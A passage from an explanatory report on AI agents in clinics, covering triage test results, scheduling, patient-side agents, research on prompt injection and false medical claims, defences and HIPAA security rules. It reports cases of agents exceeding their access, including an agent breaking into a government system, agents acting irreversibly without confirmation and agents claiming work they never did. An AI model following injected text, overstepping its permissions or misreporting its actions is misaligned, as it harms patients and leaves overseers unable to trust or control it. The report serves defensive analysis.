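An intake agent that leads the conversation should do better than a chatbot that waits for questions, and AMIE's supervisors thought it asked appropriate questions. The Oxford participants were also healthy people playing a part, and the models they used are now old. But a stronger model would not necessarily solve the problem, because even a perfect diagnostician depends on what the patient reports and what the patient does afterwards.

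Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with a language model playing the participant. These simulated users did better than the real ones, and their results only weakly predicted which scenarios people would struggle with. A vendor's report that its agent has safely handled thousands of simulated patients therefore may not show how safely it will handle real ones.

Choosing the right level of care was harder than naming a condition. Even with the full scenario, the models picked the correct course of action 56.3% of the time on average. Participants who used the models did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group. All groups tended to underestimate urgency.

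### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that gives health guidance. Like a clinic's triage agent, it tells people how soon to seek care. In February, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reported that the service under-triaged 52% of emergencies, rating them as less urgent than they were.

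The test used 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex and whether a relative had played down the symptoms. The 52% comes from four of those cases, which described either a severe asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. ChatGPT Health recommended a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours in 33 of the 64 responses to these cases, and 28 of those 33 concerned asthma. It made no such errors in another 128 responses about strokes, severe allergic reactions and two other textbook emergencies. It seems to have recognised dramatic emergencies but underestimated ones where the patient was still getting worse.

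A relative's reassurance also made the advice more likely to change in borderline cases, though the advice usually stayed within the range that doctors considered acceptable. The banner that directs people to a suicide crisis line appeared inconsistently. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, it appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when the message also included normal test results. A clinic's agent often has access to the patient's test results, so this kind of failure is worth testing for specifically.

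Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues argued in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) that the format of Ramaswamy and colleagues' test had caused many of the errors. Ramaswamy and colleagues had required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters and forbidden it to ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the same 60 cases, in several formats, to six general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They could not retest ChatGPT Health because it was unavailable in Australia.

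With the original format, the six models under-triaged the four emergency cases in 17% of responses. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, the figure rose to 50%. It fell back to 21% when the models had to answer the rewritten cases by choosing a letter. In every free-text answer counted as an error, the model recommended same-day care, which the scoring treated as less than an emergency. In 60% of the free-text answers, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on something the patient still had to check or report.

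An asthma case that the researchers wrote showed the opposite pattern. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to choose a lettered answer, but in all 25 when it could answer freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended it in none of the lettered attempts and all 25 of the free ones. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

The criticism weakens the 52% as an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health fails in ordinary use, but it does not show that the service is safe. A person having a severe asthma attack who reads "get seen today, and go to the emergency department if your breathing worsens" may wait several hours. Whether that advice counts as a triage error depends on what the person does next, which written cases cannot measure.

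### Stronger models, same kind of test

Later models have still made triage errors on written cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three models on 150 questions about breathing problems, 50 of them high-risk. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of the high-risk questions, compared with 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for Grok 4.1.

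The way a question is framed can matter as much as the choice of model. Gökmen, Maden and Zengin (2026), in *Prompt Framing Modulates Safety in Shoulder and Elbow Red-Flag Vignettes*, gave GPT-5.2 Instant 24 cases with warning signs of an urgent problem, such as an infected joint. They kept the facts of each case the same but told the model it was addressing a patient, a general physician or an orthopaedic surgeon. The model under-triaged 10 of the 24 cases when addressing a patient and 3 when addressing a surgeon. Perhaps an instruction to use friendly language also makes the advice more reassuring. A clinic that asks its agent for a warm tone should check whether this affects how the agent judges urgency.

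The best systems now diagnose simulated cases much more accurately than generalist doctors. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, which coordinates several AI agents like a panel of doctors. Both the system and the physicians in the comparison worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% correctly and physicians with reference materials diagnosed 36% correctly, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). On more typical emergency department cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

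According to *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, much of the improvement came from the underlying models, and the panel arrangement added to it. The report adds that specialists, who would normally handle such difficult cases, did not take part. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish any effect on patients' outcomes and that a hospital study is planned.

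Microsoft's test resembles intake more than multiple-choice questions do, because the system had to decide what to ask. But a simulated case has consistent facts and a known answer. Real patients forget dates, contradict themselves, play down symptoms that frighten them and sometimes close the app halfway through. Many have nothing seriously wrong, and an agent must recognise this to avoid sending everyone to hospital. The study is good evidence that medical reasoning is no longer the main obstacle, so it is now more important to test how well agents get information from people.

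### What a small miss rate means for a busy clinic

Suppose that an agent handles 10,000 patient contacts, that 2% of them are emergencies and that the agent has a sensitivity of 95%, meaning that it recognises 95% of emergencies. Then:

10,000 × 0.02 = 200 emergencies

200 × 0.95 = 190 recognised

200 − 190 = 10 missed

The ten people whose emergencies the agent missed would be hard to find. If the agent also wrongly flagged 10% of the other 9,800 contacts as emergencies, it would raise 980 false alarms along with the 190 correct ones, so only about one alert in six would be an emergency. The remaining 8,830 patients would be told that their problem could wait, which would be correct for all but ten. A manager who read a random sample of 100 of those 8,830 conversations would have about a 90% chance of seeing no missed emergency.

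The table applies miss rates from the written tests to the same 200 emergencies. The tests covered different conditions and defined urgency differently, so the numbers show how much the miss rate matters but do not predict what would happen in a clinic.

| Assumed miss rate | Where the rate comes from | Missed out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | The example above | 10 |
| 8% | ChatGPT-5.5, breathing problems | 16 |
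| 17% | Six models, four emergency cases, original format | 33 |
| 22% | Grok 4.1, breathing problems | 44 |
| 42% | GPT-5.2 Instant, shoulder and elbow cases, addressing a patient | 83 |
| 52% | ChatGPT Health, four emergency cases | 103 |

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of triage when emergencies are rare. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports that six models were right 89% of the time, but half of its 50 cases needed immediate emergency care. Software that sent everyone to the emergency department would score 50% on that test but only 2% in the example above. Software that never sent anyone there would score 98% in the same example and miss all 200 emergencies.

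Small trials also include too few emergencies to settle the question. A study of 100 ordinary contacts would include about two. Estimating a sensitivity of around 95% to within three percentage points takes about 200 emergencies, and so about 10,000 contacts. Researchers would also have to follow up the patients the agent judged non-urgent to find the emergencies it missed. The result would be most useful when compared with the miss rate of the nurses or call handlers who do the job now, because they miss emergencies too.

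### Scheduling and phone calls

The figures released by vendors and health systems for phone agents, such as the UC San Diego Health and Duke Cancer Institute figures described earlier, mostly measure time saved or calls diverted. They are useful for planning staff but can't be used to answer most questions about safety.

- **Completed calls.** AWS's estimate of how many calls are routine is the share its agents might handle, not the share they complete. A completion rate also needs a careful definition, since a caller who gives up and hangs up can look the same in the data as one who got what they wanted.
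- **Wrong bookings.** The released figures do not include how often an agent chose the wrong clinician, visit length or location. Clinics could estimate this from the appointments that staff later have to change.
- **Missed urgent symptoms.** Duke could look for these by checking what happened, over the following days, to the callers who did not go straight to a nurse.
- **Caller identification.** AWS reports the time that its identity check saves, not how often the check matches a caller to the wrong patient. At the roughly 38,000 calls a week implied by the San Diego figures, one wrong match in 10,000 calls would open the wrong patient's record about four times a week.

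Choosing an appointment date is also a decision about urgency, though vendors often present scheduling as administrative work. If a caller reports new chest tightness and an agent offers the next free appointment, three weeks away, the agent has performed triage, even if its instructions forbid clinical advice.

The reason a patient gives when booking is not always reliable either. In the AMIE study, 2 of the 114 patients who began a conversation wanted to discuss something other than the complaint in their chart, one about pregnancy and the other about mental health. Sorin and Klang cite a study of 6,722 emergency department patients in which the patient's and the physician's descriptions of the main complaint disagreed in 32.6% of cases. A scheduling agent that accepts the first reason a patient gives will sometimes book the wrong kind of visit. Asking about other symptoms would help, but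 then the agent is doing intake and needs the same testing as an intake agent.

### Should clinics accept bookings from patients' own agents?

Patients are starting to have their own agents, which can fill in forms and make calls. In November, *Patients' AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling* (Bruce, 2026) reported the view of Nabile Safdar, chief AI officer at Emory Healthcare, that these agents are coming and that health systems must choose between blocking them and building their own.

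Completely blocking agents that act for patients would be difficult, because an agent that phones with a natural voice may be hard to tell from a person. It would also exclude some of the people who benefit most from these agents, those who struggle with phone menus and portals, such as people with disabilities or those who look after a sick relative. Clinics already let family members book on a patient's behalf.

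A clinic needs to know that the patient authorised the agent, and for what. An agent could, without penalty, hold appointments at five clinics while it looks for the earliest one, keeping four slots from other patients. If the clinic's agent requests symptoms, the patient's agent may supply outdated or guessed information. The patient's account would then pass through two models before a nurse saw it.

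A clinic could reasonably accept these agents for routine visits but require the patient to answer any question about symptoms in person. It could give the agent limited access through the patient's portal account, cap the number of appointments the agent can hold and ask the patient to confirm each one. This policy would keep most of the convenience, but it is untested. Messages from an outside agent also raise a security problem, which the next section covers.

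### A false diagnosis in a London patient's record

Documented failures in everyday use are much rarer than failures in tests, partly because clinics have little reason to publish them. In July 2025, Fortune reported one in Britain's National Health Service. A healthy man in his twenties was invited to a diabetic eye screening after an AI tool that his general practice used to summarise documents wrongly added diabetes and suspected heart disease to his record. He had actually gone to hospital with tonsillitis.

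The practice did have human review. It said a staff member noticed the mistake and began to correct it, but got distracted and saved the original version. The false diagnosis then triggered the screening invitation automatically, like any other diagnosis in the record. The error came to light because the patient knew he wasn't diabetic and a nurse questioned the entry when he came in for a blood test.

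The error did little harm, and it was unusually easy to discover because it produced a letter that made no sense to its recipient. Had the tool left out a real diagnosis of diabetes, no letter would have arrived and the patient might have noticed nothing. Public reports of failures will therefore tend to overrepresent invented facts. Omissions may be common. Sorin and Klang cite a study in which GPT-4, now an old model, left out clinically relevant information from 47% of its summaries of 100 emergency department notes. Clinics that want to find omissions will have to compare summaries with the original documents.

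## Can text from a patient or a third party make an agent misbehave?

In laboratory tests, misleading text has often changed a model's medical advice and has sometimes made an agent disclose records or misuse its tools. There is much less evidence about attacks on real clinics. Security researchers call it prompt injection when someone deliberately places text in an agent's input and the model treats it as an instruction, against the operator's wishes. Researchers have found several defences that reduce the risk but none that removes it.

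### Why the weakness exists

In the earlier refill request example, ordinary software joined the clinic's instructions, the patient's message, the PDF and parts of her chart into a single input. The model processes this input as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts what comes next. Developers can label the clinic's instructions and train the model to give them priority. The model will then probably follow them, but a persuasive passage elsewhere in the input can still change its answer.

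In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on websites in which text typed into a form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately, so that it never runs the data. Language models don't separate instructions from data, so he thinks there may never be a complete fix for prompt injection. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that others can trick it into using the powers it holds on the clinic's behalf.

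In a direct injection, the person using the agent writes the injected text, for example in a portal message. In an indirect injection, the text is in something else the agent reads, such as a document, an email or an old chart entry, and the patient and the clinic may both be unaware of it.

A false detail can mislead a model without containing any instruction, and it is often an honest mistake. The woman with swollen ankles might misremember her dose, or the urgent care centre's PDF might list a drug she stopped taking last year. A filter that looks for hidden commands would not catch either error.

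### What could go wrong in a clinic

The agent could give unsafe advice, such as telling someone with chest pain to wait for a routine appointment. It could also reveal information about other patients. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, an October 2026 paper written for health systems, warns of serious privacy breaches if a poorly secured model has access to confidential records. An agent with tools could take a wrong action, such as renewing a drug that a nurse should have reviewed.

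A false chart entry could do harm for longer than any of these. The false diagnosis in the London case described earlier took effect without any attacker, and one that an attacker inserted would probably spread the same way. The attacker would not need to do anything more, because later staff and software would rely on the entry without knowing where it came from.

### How often attacks change medical advice

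Attacks succeeded almost every time in a simulation published in *JAMA Network Open*. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) tested three small commercial models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, on scripted conversations between a patient and a chatbot in 12 medical scenarios. Each model ran each scenario three times with an attack and three times without. The attacks aimed to make the model recommend something unsafe, ranging from red ginseng for a patient with diabetes to thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for a pregnant woman with nausea.

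The attacks succeeded in 102 of 108 conversations (94.4%), while the models made the same unsafe recommendations in only 4 of the 108 conversations without an attack. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite failed every time. Claude 3 Haiku failed in 30 of 36 conversations but refused all three times to recommend thalidomide. The models still gave the unsafe advice in 69.4% of the attacked conversations after the simulated patient had asked about safety.

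Lee and colleagues then tried the thalidomide scenario on three larger models, five times each. The attack worked every time on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and four times on Claude Sonnet 4.5. These results show that the larger models were vulnerable but give a poor estimate of how often they would fail, because five successes in five attempts are statistically compatible with a true rate of only about 50%. This second test assumed that malicious software on the patient's device had altered the message. An attacker with that much control might be able to change the reply on the patient's screen without fooling the model.

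*MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) compared direct and indirect attacks on 13 open models, six of which had extra medical training. Another model scored the harm in each answer from 0 to 4, with 3 or more counted as severe. Depending on the model, direct attacks led to severe harm in 64% to 99% of cases, and indirect attacks in 2% to 64%. Even under indirect attack, at least 53% of each model's answers scored 2 or more. Medical training did not help much, and the four models with the highest rates of severe harm under direct attack all had it.

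The absolute rates in that benchmark are probably too high, because the scoring model produced a usable verdict only 72.8% of the time, and Lee, Jang and Choi counted the unusable verdicts as harmful. The results for each model come from 131 attacks, as most of the benchmark's 9,697 items are ordinary or borderline questions. The models are also old, from the generation of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, which came out in 2024. The comparison between models is more reliable, at least for direct attacks, because a second scoring model ranked the models in much the same order.

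### Does a team of models resist better?

Some medical systems ask several models to discuss a case, in the hope that they will correct each other. *The Model Knows Better* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, October 2026) tested whether this also protects against injection. The study gave 591 questions from the US medical licensing exam to two such systems, MDAgents and MedAgents, and to single models. It used eight kinds of attack, each arguing for a particular wrong answer, and measured how often a correct answer changed to the one the attacker wanted.

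| System | Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | Qwen3.8-27B | 28.7% |
| MDAgents | Qwen3.8-27B | 26.8% |
| MedAgents | Qwen3.8-27B | 21.7% |
| Single model | Llama-3.3-70B | 52.2% |
| MDAgents | Llama-3.3-70B | 60.9% |

MedAgents did somewhat better than a single model, but MDAgents did worse when it ran on Llama. Discussion helps when the participants make different mistakes, and here they had all read the same false passage. Without an attack, most members of an MDAgents team running on Llama agreed on a wrong answer in about one in five cases. With an attack, this rose to almost two thirds of cases, and the wrong answer they agreed on was nearly always the attacker's.

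A clinic could make the same mistake by using a second model to check the first. If both read the same PDF, their agreement is weak evidence that the answer is right. The second model would be more useful if it had different information, such as the pharmacy's record of the prescription.

### False details that look official

Patients and other clinics make honest mistakes far more often than anyone attacks an agent. *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 10,932 questions, is the best test of how models handle false medical claims. It presents each question twice, the second time with a plausible false statement that supports a wrong answer. Across 11 model configurations, average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0%, and the models changed 51.5% of their originally correct answers.

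The models changed a correct answer in 18.5% of cases when the claim seemed to come from the patient, 65.2% when it was a plain statement of fact, and 69.5% when it seemed to come from an authority, such as a guideline or a discharge note. In the refill example, the PDF may therefore be a greater risk than the woman's own messages.

These figures also suggest a danger in summaries, though the study did not test it. Suppose a patient writes that she thinks her kidneys are fine, and an intake agent records "normal kidney function". The chart no longer shows that this was only the patient's belief, so the next model to read it cannot tell. Agents should keep the source of each statement when they summarise, as careful clinicians do when they write "patient reports".

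The test was harsher than most clinical work, because the models usually had no true statement to weigh against the false one. When Zhou and colleagues gave the models a true statement supporting the correct answer, along with false statements supporting every other answer, the models abandoned only 18.7% of their correct answers. A real chart often contains evidence on both sides, but a new patient's chart may contain very little, and an intake agent handles many new patients.

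### Are newer models safer?

Newer models seem to have become good at refusing obvious misuse, but they still accept false medical claims that look legitimate.

In a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan, 464 people made 272,000 attempts to mislead 13 leading models with indirect injections during non-medical tasks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are much lower than those in the medical simulations, partly because they include all the contestants' failed experiments, whereas the medical researchers mostly chose their attacks in advance.

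A low rate per attempt does not help much against an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 would succeed is:

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

Real attempts are not independent, because a model that resists one version may resist similar ones, and attackers learn from their failures. A clinic can make repeated attempts harder by limiting how many messages an account can send and investigating actions the software has blocked.

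False claims still mislead models released in 2026. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-5.4 changed 36.1% of its correct answers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed 39.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed 65.0%, each at the higher of two reasoning settings. More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 and Claude slightly but made Gemini worse. Gemini was also the most accurate on the original questions, so a clinic choosing a model by exam score would have picked one of the easiest to mislead.

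*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) found a similar contrast in simulated medical agents with tools. Leading models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, rarely gave out unnecessary personal information. But models readily accepted instructions to ignore a recorded allergy, apparently because these resembled a clinician's judgement. Direct attacks generally worked better than indirect ones. In one comparison, a later model completed clinical tasks better but was also easier to manipulate.

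None of these tests included the strongest models available in late 2026. Those models may do better, but the figures above do not show steady improvement, so a clinic should ask for test results on the exact version it uses.

### What defences achieve, and what they cost

The simplest defence is to warn the model. When Zhou and colleagues told three models that the added medical information might be false, the share of correct answers they abandoned fell by 10 to 14 percentage points, but most of the problem remained. On the hardest questions, web search helped Gemini 3.1 Pro more than the warning did, reducing the share from 81.5% to 16.1%. The smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still changed 40.7% of its correct answers when it could search the web.

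Filters try to remove suspicious text before the main model reads it. In the MPIB tests, a small model that rewrote the user's message reduced severe harm from direct attacks on the largest Qwen model from 65.7% to 50.7%. That was the best result against direct attacks for any combination of model and defence. Stronger defences made some models refuse harmless questions more often. For Meditron-70B, a medical model, a combined defence reduced severe harm from indirect attacks from 53.1% to 37.5% but raised wrongful refusals from 16.0% to 33.6%. An agent that refuses a third of ordinary questions would send most of those questions back to the nurses.

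Sakib and colleagues compared seven defences and found that the best still let 10% to 24% of attacks succeed. Most of the defences look for instructions, so they missed false passages that read like clinical notes. Yet a model that had followed such a passage usually rejected it when the researchers separately asked whether the patient's findings supported it.

They built a defence on this result. One model separates the patient's findings, such as symptoms and test results, from the judgements in the record, such as diagnoses and recommendations. If any judgement supports the system's answer, another model checks each one against the findings alone. The software removes any that fail this check, and the system answers again. On the exam questions, this reduced the attack success rate to between 4% and 7%. Accuracy without an attack changed by less than one percentage point, and the extra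 processing cost about $2 per 1,000 records.

The defence's main drawback was that it removed some good information. On the hardest set of questions, a true note pointing to the right answer raised accuracy from 37% to 83% without the defence, but only to 52% with it, because the checker removed notes it could not confirm. This would matter for letters from specialists, whose conclusions a general model may not be able to verify. The defence also does not check whether the findings are true, so it would not catch a false blood pressure reading. Attackers who could revise their text after seeing the system's answers still succeeded in 27% to 35% of cases, compared with 54% to 84% without the defence.

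### Restricting what the agent can do

The other approach is to assume that the model will sometimes follow instructions it shouldn't, and to limit the damage. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (Kearns, 2026) tested this on an application that writes hospital reports, using synthetic patient records and five small commercial models. In the original design, one agent had every tool and all the data. The new design divided the work among several agents, gave each only the tools and data for its own task, and blocked any tool call not on an approved list. It also screened requests for suspicious text.

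The success rate of attacks through reference records fell from 31% to 10%, and that of attacks through free-text chart fields fell from 42% to 25%. A third kind of attack, which had worked 59% of the time, became impossible because users could no longer alter the model's input directly. The size of the improvement depended heavily on the attacker's goal.

| Attacker's goal | Success, old design | Success, new design |
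|---|---|---|
| Change the diagnosis through a chart field | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Change the diagnosis through a reference record | 48.0% | 20.0% |
| Disclose patient data or the system's hidden settings | 12.9% | 4.3% |
| Make the agent misuse a tool | 28.0% | 0% |
| Replace the report with other text | 40.0% | 0% |

No attack on the new design disclosed a patient's record. Seven tool attacks that had worked before now failed. In six of them, the model still tried to make the forbidden call, but ordinary software blocked it. Another 35 attacks still succeeded, and 32 of those changed the patient's Covid-19 result or its stated probability. The agent needed no special access to do this because its job was to write the diagnosis.

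The new design also made the reports more accurate, which is unusual for a security measure. With it, 86.5% met all of Kearns's criteria, compared with 72.5% before, perhaps because smaller tasks were easier for the models. Typical reports took between 5 and 72 seconds longer. For four of the five models, the cost per report rose by no more than 20%, and it fell slightly in two cases. For the smallest model, it rose by 51% on the more complex reports.

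The comparison makes the new design look somewhat better than it is because the old one was badly insecure. Kearns also scored the attacks alone, knowing which design had produced each report, and did not test attackers who adapted to the new controls. The difference between the goals is still persuasive because it follows from how the controls work. They can stop an agent from opening another patient's chart, but they can't verify that a diagnosis is true.

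### Is limiting access better than filtering?

David C argues that designers should mainly limit what the system can do, using fixed safeguards outside the model, rather than rely on keeping malicious text out. An attack can be reworded in endless ways, so a filter will miss some versions, but an agent cannot misuse a tool it does not have. He recommends a rule from an online discussion that when a model reads text from someone, its powers should shrink to what that person is allowed to do.

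The results from Kearns mostly support him. Screening requests accounted for at most 6 of the 43 attacks that the new design stopped, and the approved list of tools accounted for another 6. The study could not attribute the other 31 to any particular control, so it does not prove that access limits stopped most of the attacks.

The usual reply is that an agent without access is not much use. The rule's author acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents", according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. In the refill example, a stranger at an urgent care centre wrote the PDF. If the agent had only that stranger's permissions while reading it, the agent could not look at the patient's chart and so could not compare the two medication lists.

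For most clinic work, limiting what the agent can read and do seems a workable compromise. The agent could read only the chart of the patient who sent the message, so an injection in that message could at worst reveal her own information. It could draft messages and prepare renewals, but not send or sign them. The clinic would keep much of the time saved on reading and typing, but it would lose the ability to finish requests without staff, which vendors increasingly sell.

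Access limits would not protect the content of the draft. If the PDF wrongly says that a cardiologist has already examined her ankles, the agent might leave the swelling out of its summary, and the nurse would have no reason to call. Ordinary software can insert some facts without using the model. Kearns suggests, but has not tested, copying trusted values such as test results straight into the finished report. A clinic could do the same with the drug, dose and last refill date. There is no trusted source for a patient's account of her symptoms, so a person would still need to read the original message.

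### How far do laboratory rates predict real attacks?

A laboratory success rate is only one part of the risk to patients. Roughly:

harmful attacks = attempts × share that reach the model × share that succeed × share that nobody catches

The studies above measured the third term. The researchers placed the hostile text in the model's input themselves. Clinicians scored some answers afterwards, but in none of the tests could a clinician correct an answer before it took effect. Many studies used exam questions or invented patients, and most tested models without all the protections a commercial product might have. So the 94.4% figure in *JAMA Network Open* does not mean that 94.4% of attacks on a clinic would harm someone.

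Human review would reduce the risk less than clinics might hope. In the simulation described earlier, primary care physicians missed most of the errors planted in draft replies. A successful injection may be at least as hard to notice, because the attacker wants the reply to look normal.

Nobody has published a good estimate of the number of attempts to manipulate these agents. Patients have little reason to trick an agent into giving them bad advice, so many of the direct attacks in the simulations are unlikely. Some patients would have a reason to seek an opioid or an earlier appointment. Outsiders might want to steal patient data, as criminals already do, or promote a product, as in the ginseng scenarios. These motives suggest that clinics should worry most about prescriptions, appointment priority and access to records.

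### Have attackers done this to clinics?

The public evidence so far consists mainly of demonstrated weaknesses and accidents. *Prompt injection attacks* (Armitage, 2025) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works inside Office programs. A hostile email could have made Copilot leak information without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft said it had fixed the flaw and that no customers were affected. Copilot is not a clinical product, but many clinics use Office, and Armitage, a British GP, points out that an agent in general practice might have access to thousands of patients' full records. This report covers another security test, of the company Doctronic, in its account of Utah's prescription pilot.

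Hospitals have been warned about this risk, but often without examples of real attacks. In October 2026, *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reported experts' concern that an outsider could take over a hospital's agent and use it to find sensitive information. The article described this as a possibility and named no hospital where it had happened, but one article cannot establish that there have been no attacks. A clinic that does not keep the full input to its model might not be able to tell an injection from an ordinary mistake, and might never look for one.

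Agents can also exceed their limits without being attacked. Bettelheim describes a 2024 incident in Ontario in which a transcription tool joined a meeting of hospital doctors through an old calendar invitation. It recorded their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to 65 people, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public health spending broke into non-public parts of an Australian government system holding Medicare information. KFF's *What Should Health Care Do About AI's Lack of Guardrails?* (2026) also discusses this incident.

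Tests of agents built for patients show more ordinary versions of this problem. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) found that agents commonly took irreversible actions before confirming them with the patient, and some weaker agents claimed to have completed tasks they had never carried out. GPT-5.4 passed 98% of the workflow tests, but even the stronger agents sometimes skipped a confirmation. Clinics can use ordinary software to require the patient's confirmation before the agent cancels a visit, and can check what the agent told the patient against the log of what it did.

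## Which threats do regulators recognise, and what do they require?

Government security agencies in the US and Britain describe prompt injection in detail, but their publications are only advice. The binding rules, most of which predate language models, impose general duties to protect data and make safe products. A clinic's legal duty to guard its agent against hostile text therefore depends on what those duties cover.

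### The HIPAA Security Rule in force

HHS published the Security Rule in 2003 and last revised it in 2013. It covers protected health information in electronic form and binds both clinics and their business associates. HHS restated the main duties in *HIPAA Security Rule to Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025), its proposal to overhaul the rule. An organisation must first assess the risks to three properties of the data:

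- **Confidentiality:** only authorised people and systems can see it.
- **Integrity:** nobody alters or destroys it without authority.
- **Availability:** staff can use it when they need it.

The organisation must then reduce those risks to a reasonable and appropriate level. It must repeat the assessment when its technology or operations change, so a clinic that adds an agent to its inbox needs a new assessment.

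The rule also requires organisations to protect against threats they can reasonably anticipate, but it doesn't list them. Prompt injection probably now qualifies. The US standards agency catalogued it in 2025, so a clinic that bought an agent in 2026 would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen such an attack.

Two of the rule's older provisions suit agents surprisingly well. The first allows access only to people or software programs that have been given rights to the data. This is hard to reconcile with an agent that can open every chart in the clinic when it needs only the chart of the patient who wrote. The second requires an organisation to verify that a person seeking access is who they claim to be, which applies directly to a phone agent that identifies callers.

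The Security Rule protects information, not the quality of medical advice. If hostile text makes an agent tell someone with chest pain to wait for a routine appointment, the rule may not apply, because nobody has seen or changed a record without authority. A false diagnosis that an attacker inserts into the chart is different because it damages the integrity of the data.

### What the proposed overhaul would add

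HHS issued its proposal on December 27, 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. Under the current rule, some safeguards are "addressable". An organisation can decide that encryption, for example, is not reasonable in its circumstances, if it records why and adopts an equivalent measure where that is reasonable. The proposal would make nearly all safeguards compulsory. HHS summarised the other changes in a fact sheet, and several of them would affect agents:

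- Each organisation would keep a written inventory of its technology and a map of how patient data moves through its systems, and update both at least once a year.
- It would scan its systems for known weaknesses every six months and commission a penetration test, in which a qualified person imitates a real attack, every year.
- Its business associates would confirm every year, with a written expert analysis, that they had the required technical safeguards in place.
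- A business associate that activated its emergency plan would tell the clinic within 24 hours.

HHS also expects the inventory to include AI software that handles electronic patient data or that an organisation trains on such data. The risk analysis would have to consider how much patient data the tool can access, who receives that data and who sees the output. HHS described at least the risk analysis requirements as an explanation of existing duties, so clinics should not wait for the final rule before doing the analysis.

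HHS named two kinds of AI threat. Criminals use generative AI to write more convincing phishing messages and may use it to develop malicious code. Models can also reveal personal details from their training data, so a clinic that trains a model on patient records could be disclosing them unlawfully. HHS did not mention prompt injection.

That omission could limit how much the new duties help. The six-monthly scans check for out-of-date software and missing patches, so they would not detect an agent's tendency to follow instructions in a PDF. That weakness may never have a complete fix, as discussed in the previous section. A penetration test could include attempts to mislead the agent, but the proposal does not require this, and a small practice that orders a standard test will probably get one that examines its network and passwords. Annual testing is also infrequent for a product whose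 vendor may change the underlying model several times a year. The proposal does call for more frequent tests where the risk analysis supports them, so a careful clinic could test after each model update.

The inventory and the vendor checks would probably help more. A clinic cannot restrict an agent's access if it doesn't know the agent exists, and record-system vendors now add agents to products that clinics already own.

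### The delay, and the argument about cost

HHS had planned to finish its changes to the HIPAA Security Rule in May 2026. In July, the federal regulatory agenda moved the date to July 2027 and reclassified the rule as a "long-term action" (Higgins and Hafkey, 2026, *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027*). A final rule would take effect 60 days after publication and organisations would have another 180 days to comply, so a rule published in July 2027 would bind them from around March 2028. The current Security Rule applies until then. Some existing vendor contracts could stay unchanged for up to a year after the new rule takes effect.

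The proposal attracted nearly 5,000 comments, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*. In December 2025, the College of Healthcare Information Management Executives, which represents hospitals' technology leaders, and more than 100 health systems and other organisations asked HHS to withdraw it. They argued that it would impose substantial new costs, set unreasonable deadlines and conflict with the Trump administration's policy of reducing regulation, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *HIPAA Rulemaking Delays* (2026).

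The case for the overhaul rests mainly on conventional attacks. The law firm Foley (2025) notes that HHS cited the rise in large breaches caused by hacking and ransomware between 2018 and 2023. In 2024, a ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, which processes insurance claims, caused the largest breach of health data in US history. Many breaches also seem avoidable. HHS cited a 2019 study in which 48% of respondents said their organisation had suffered a breach in the previous two years, and 60% of those said it could have happened because an available patch had not been installed. So about 29% of all respondents worked at organisations that had a breach the patch might have prevented.

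The two sides disagree most sharply about how much of this is new. HHS argued that most of the proposal spells out what the current rule already requires, so the standard 180 days would be enough to comply. Yet its own investigations suggested that many organisations do not document their security measures or keep the documents up to date. Organisations that have neglected their existing duties would face large costs, even if the legal change is small. This supports the hospitals' prediction about cost, but it also suggests that the current, more flexible wording has not worked.

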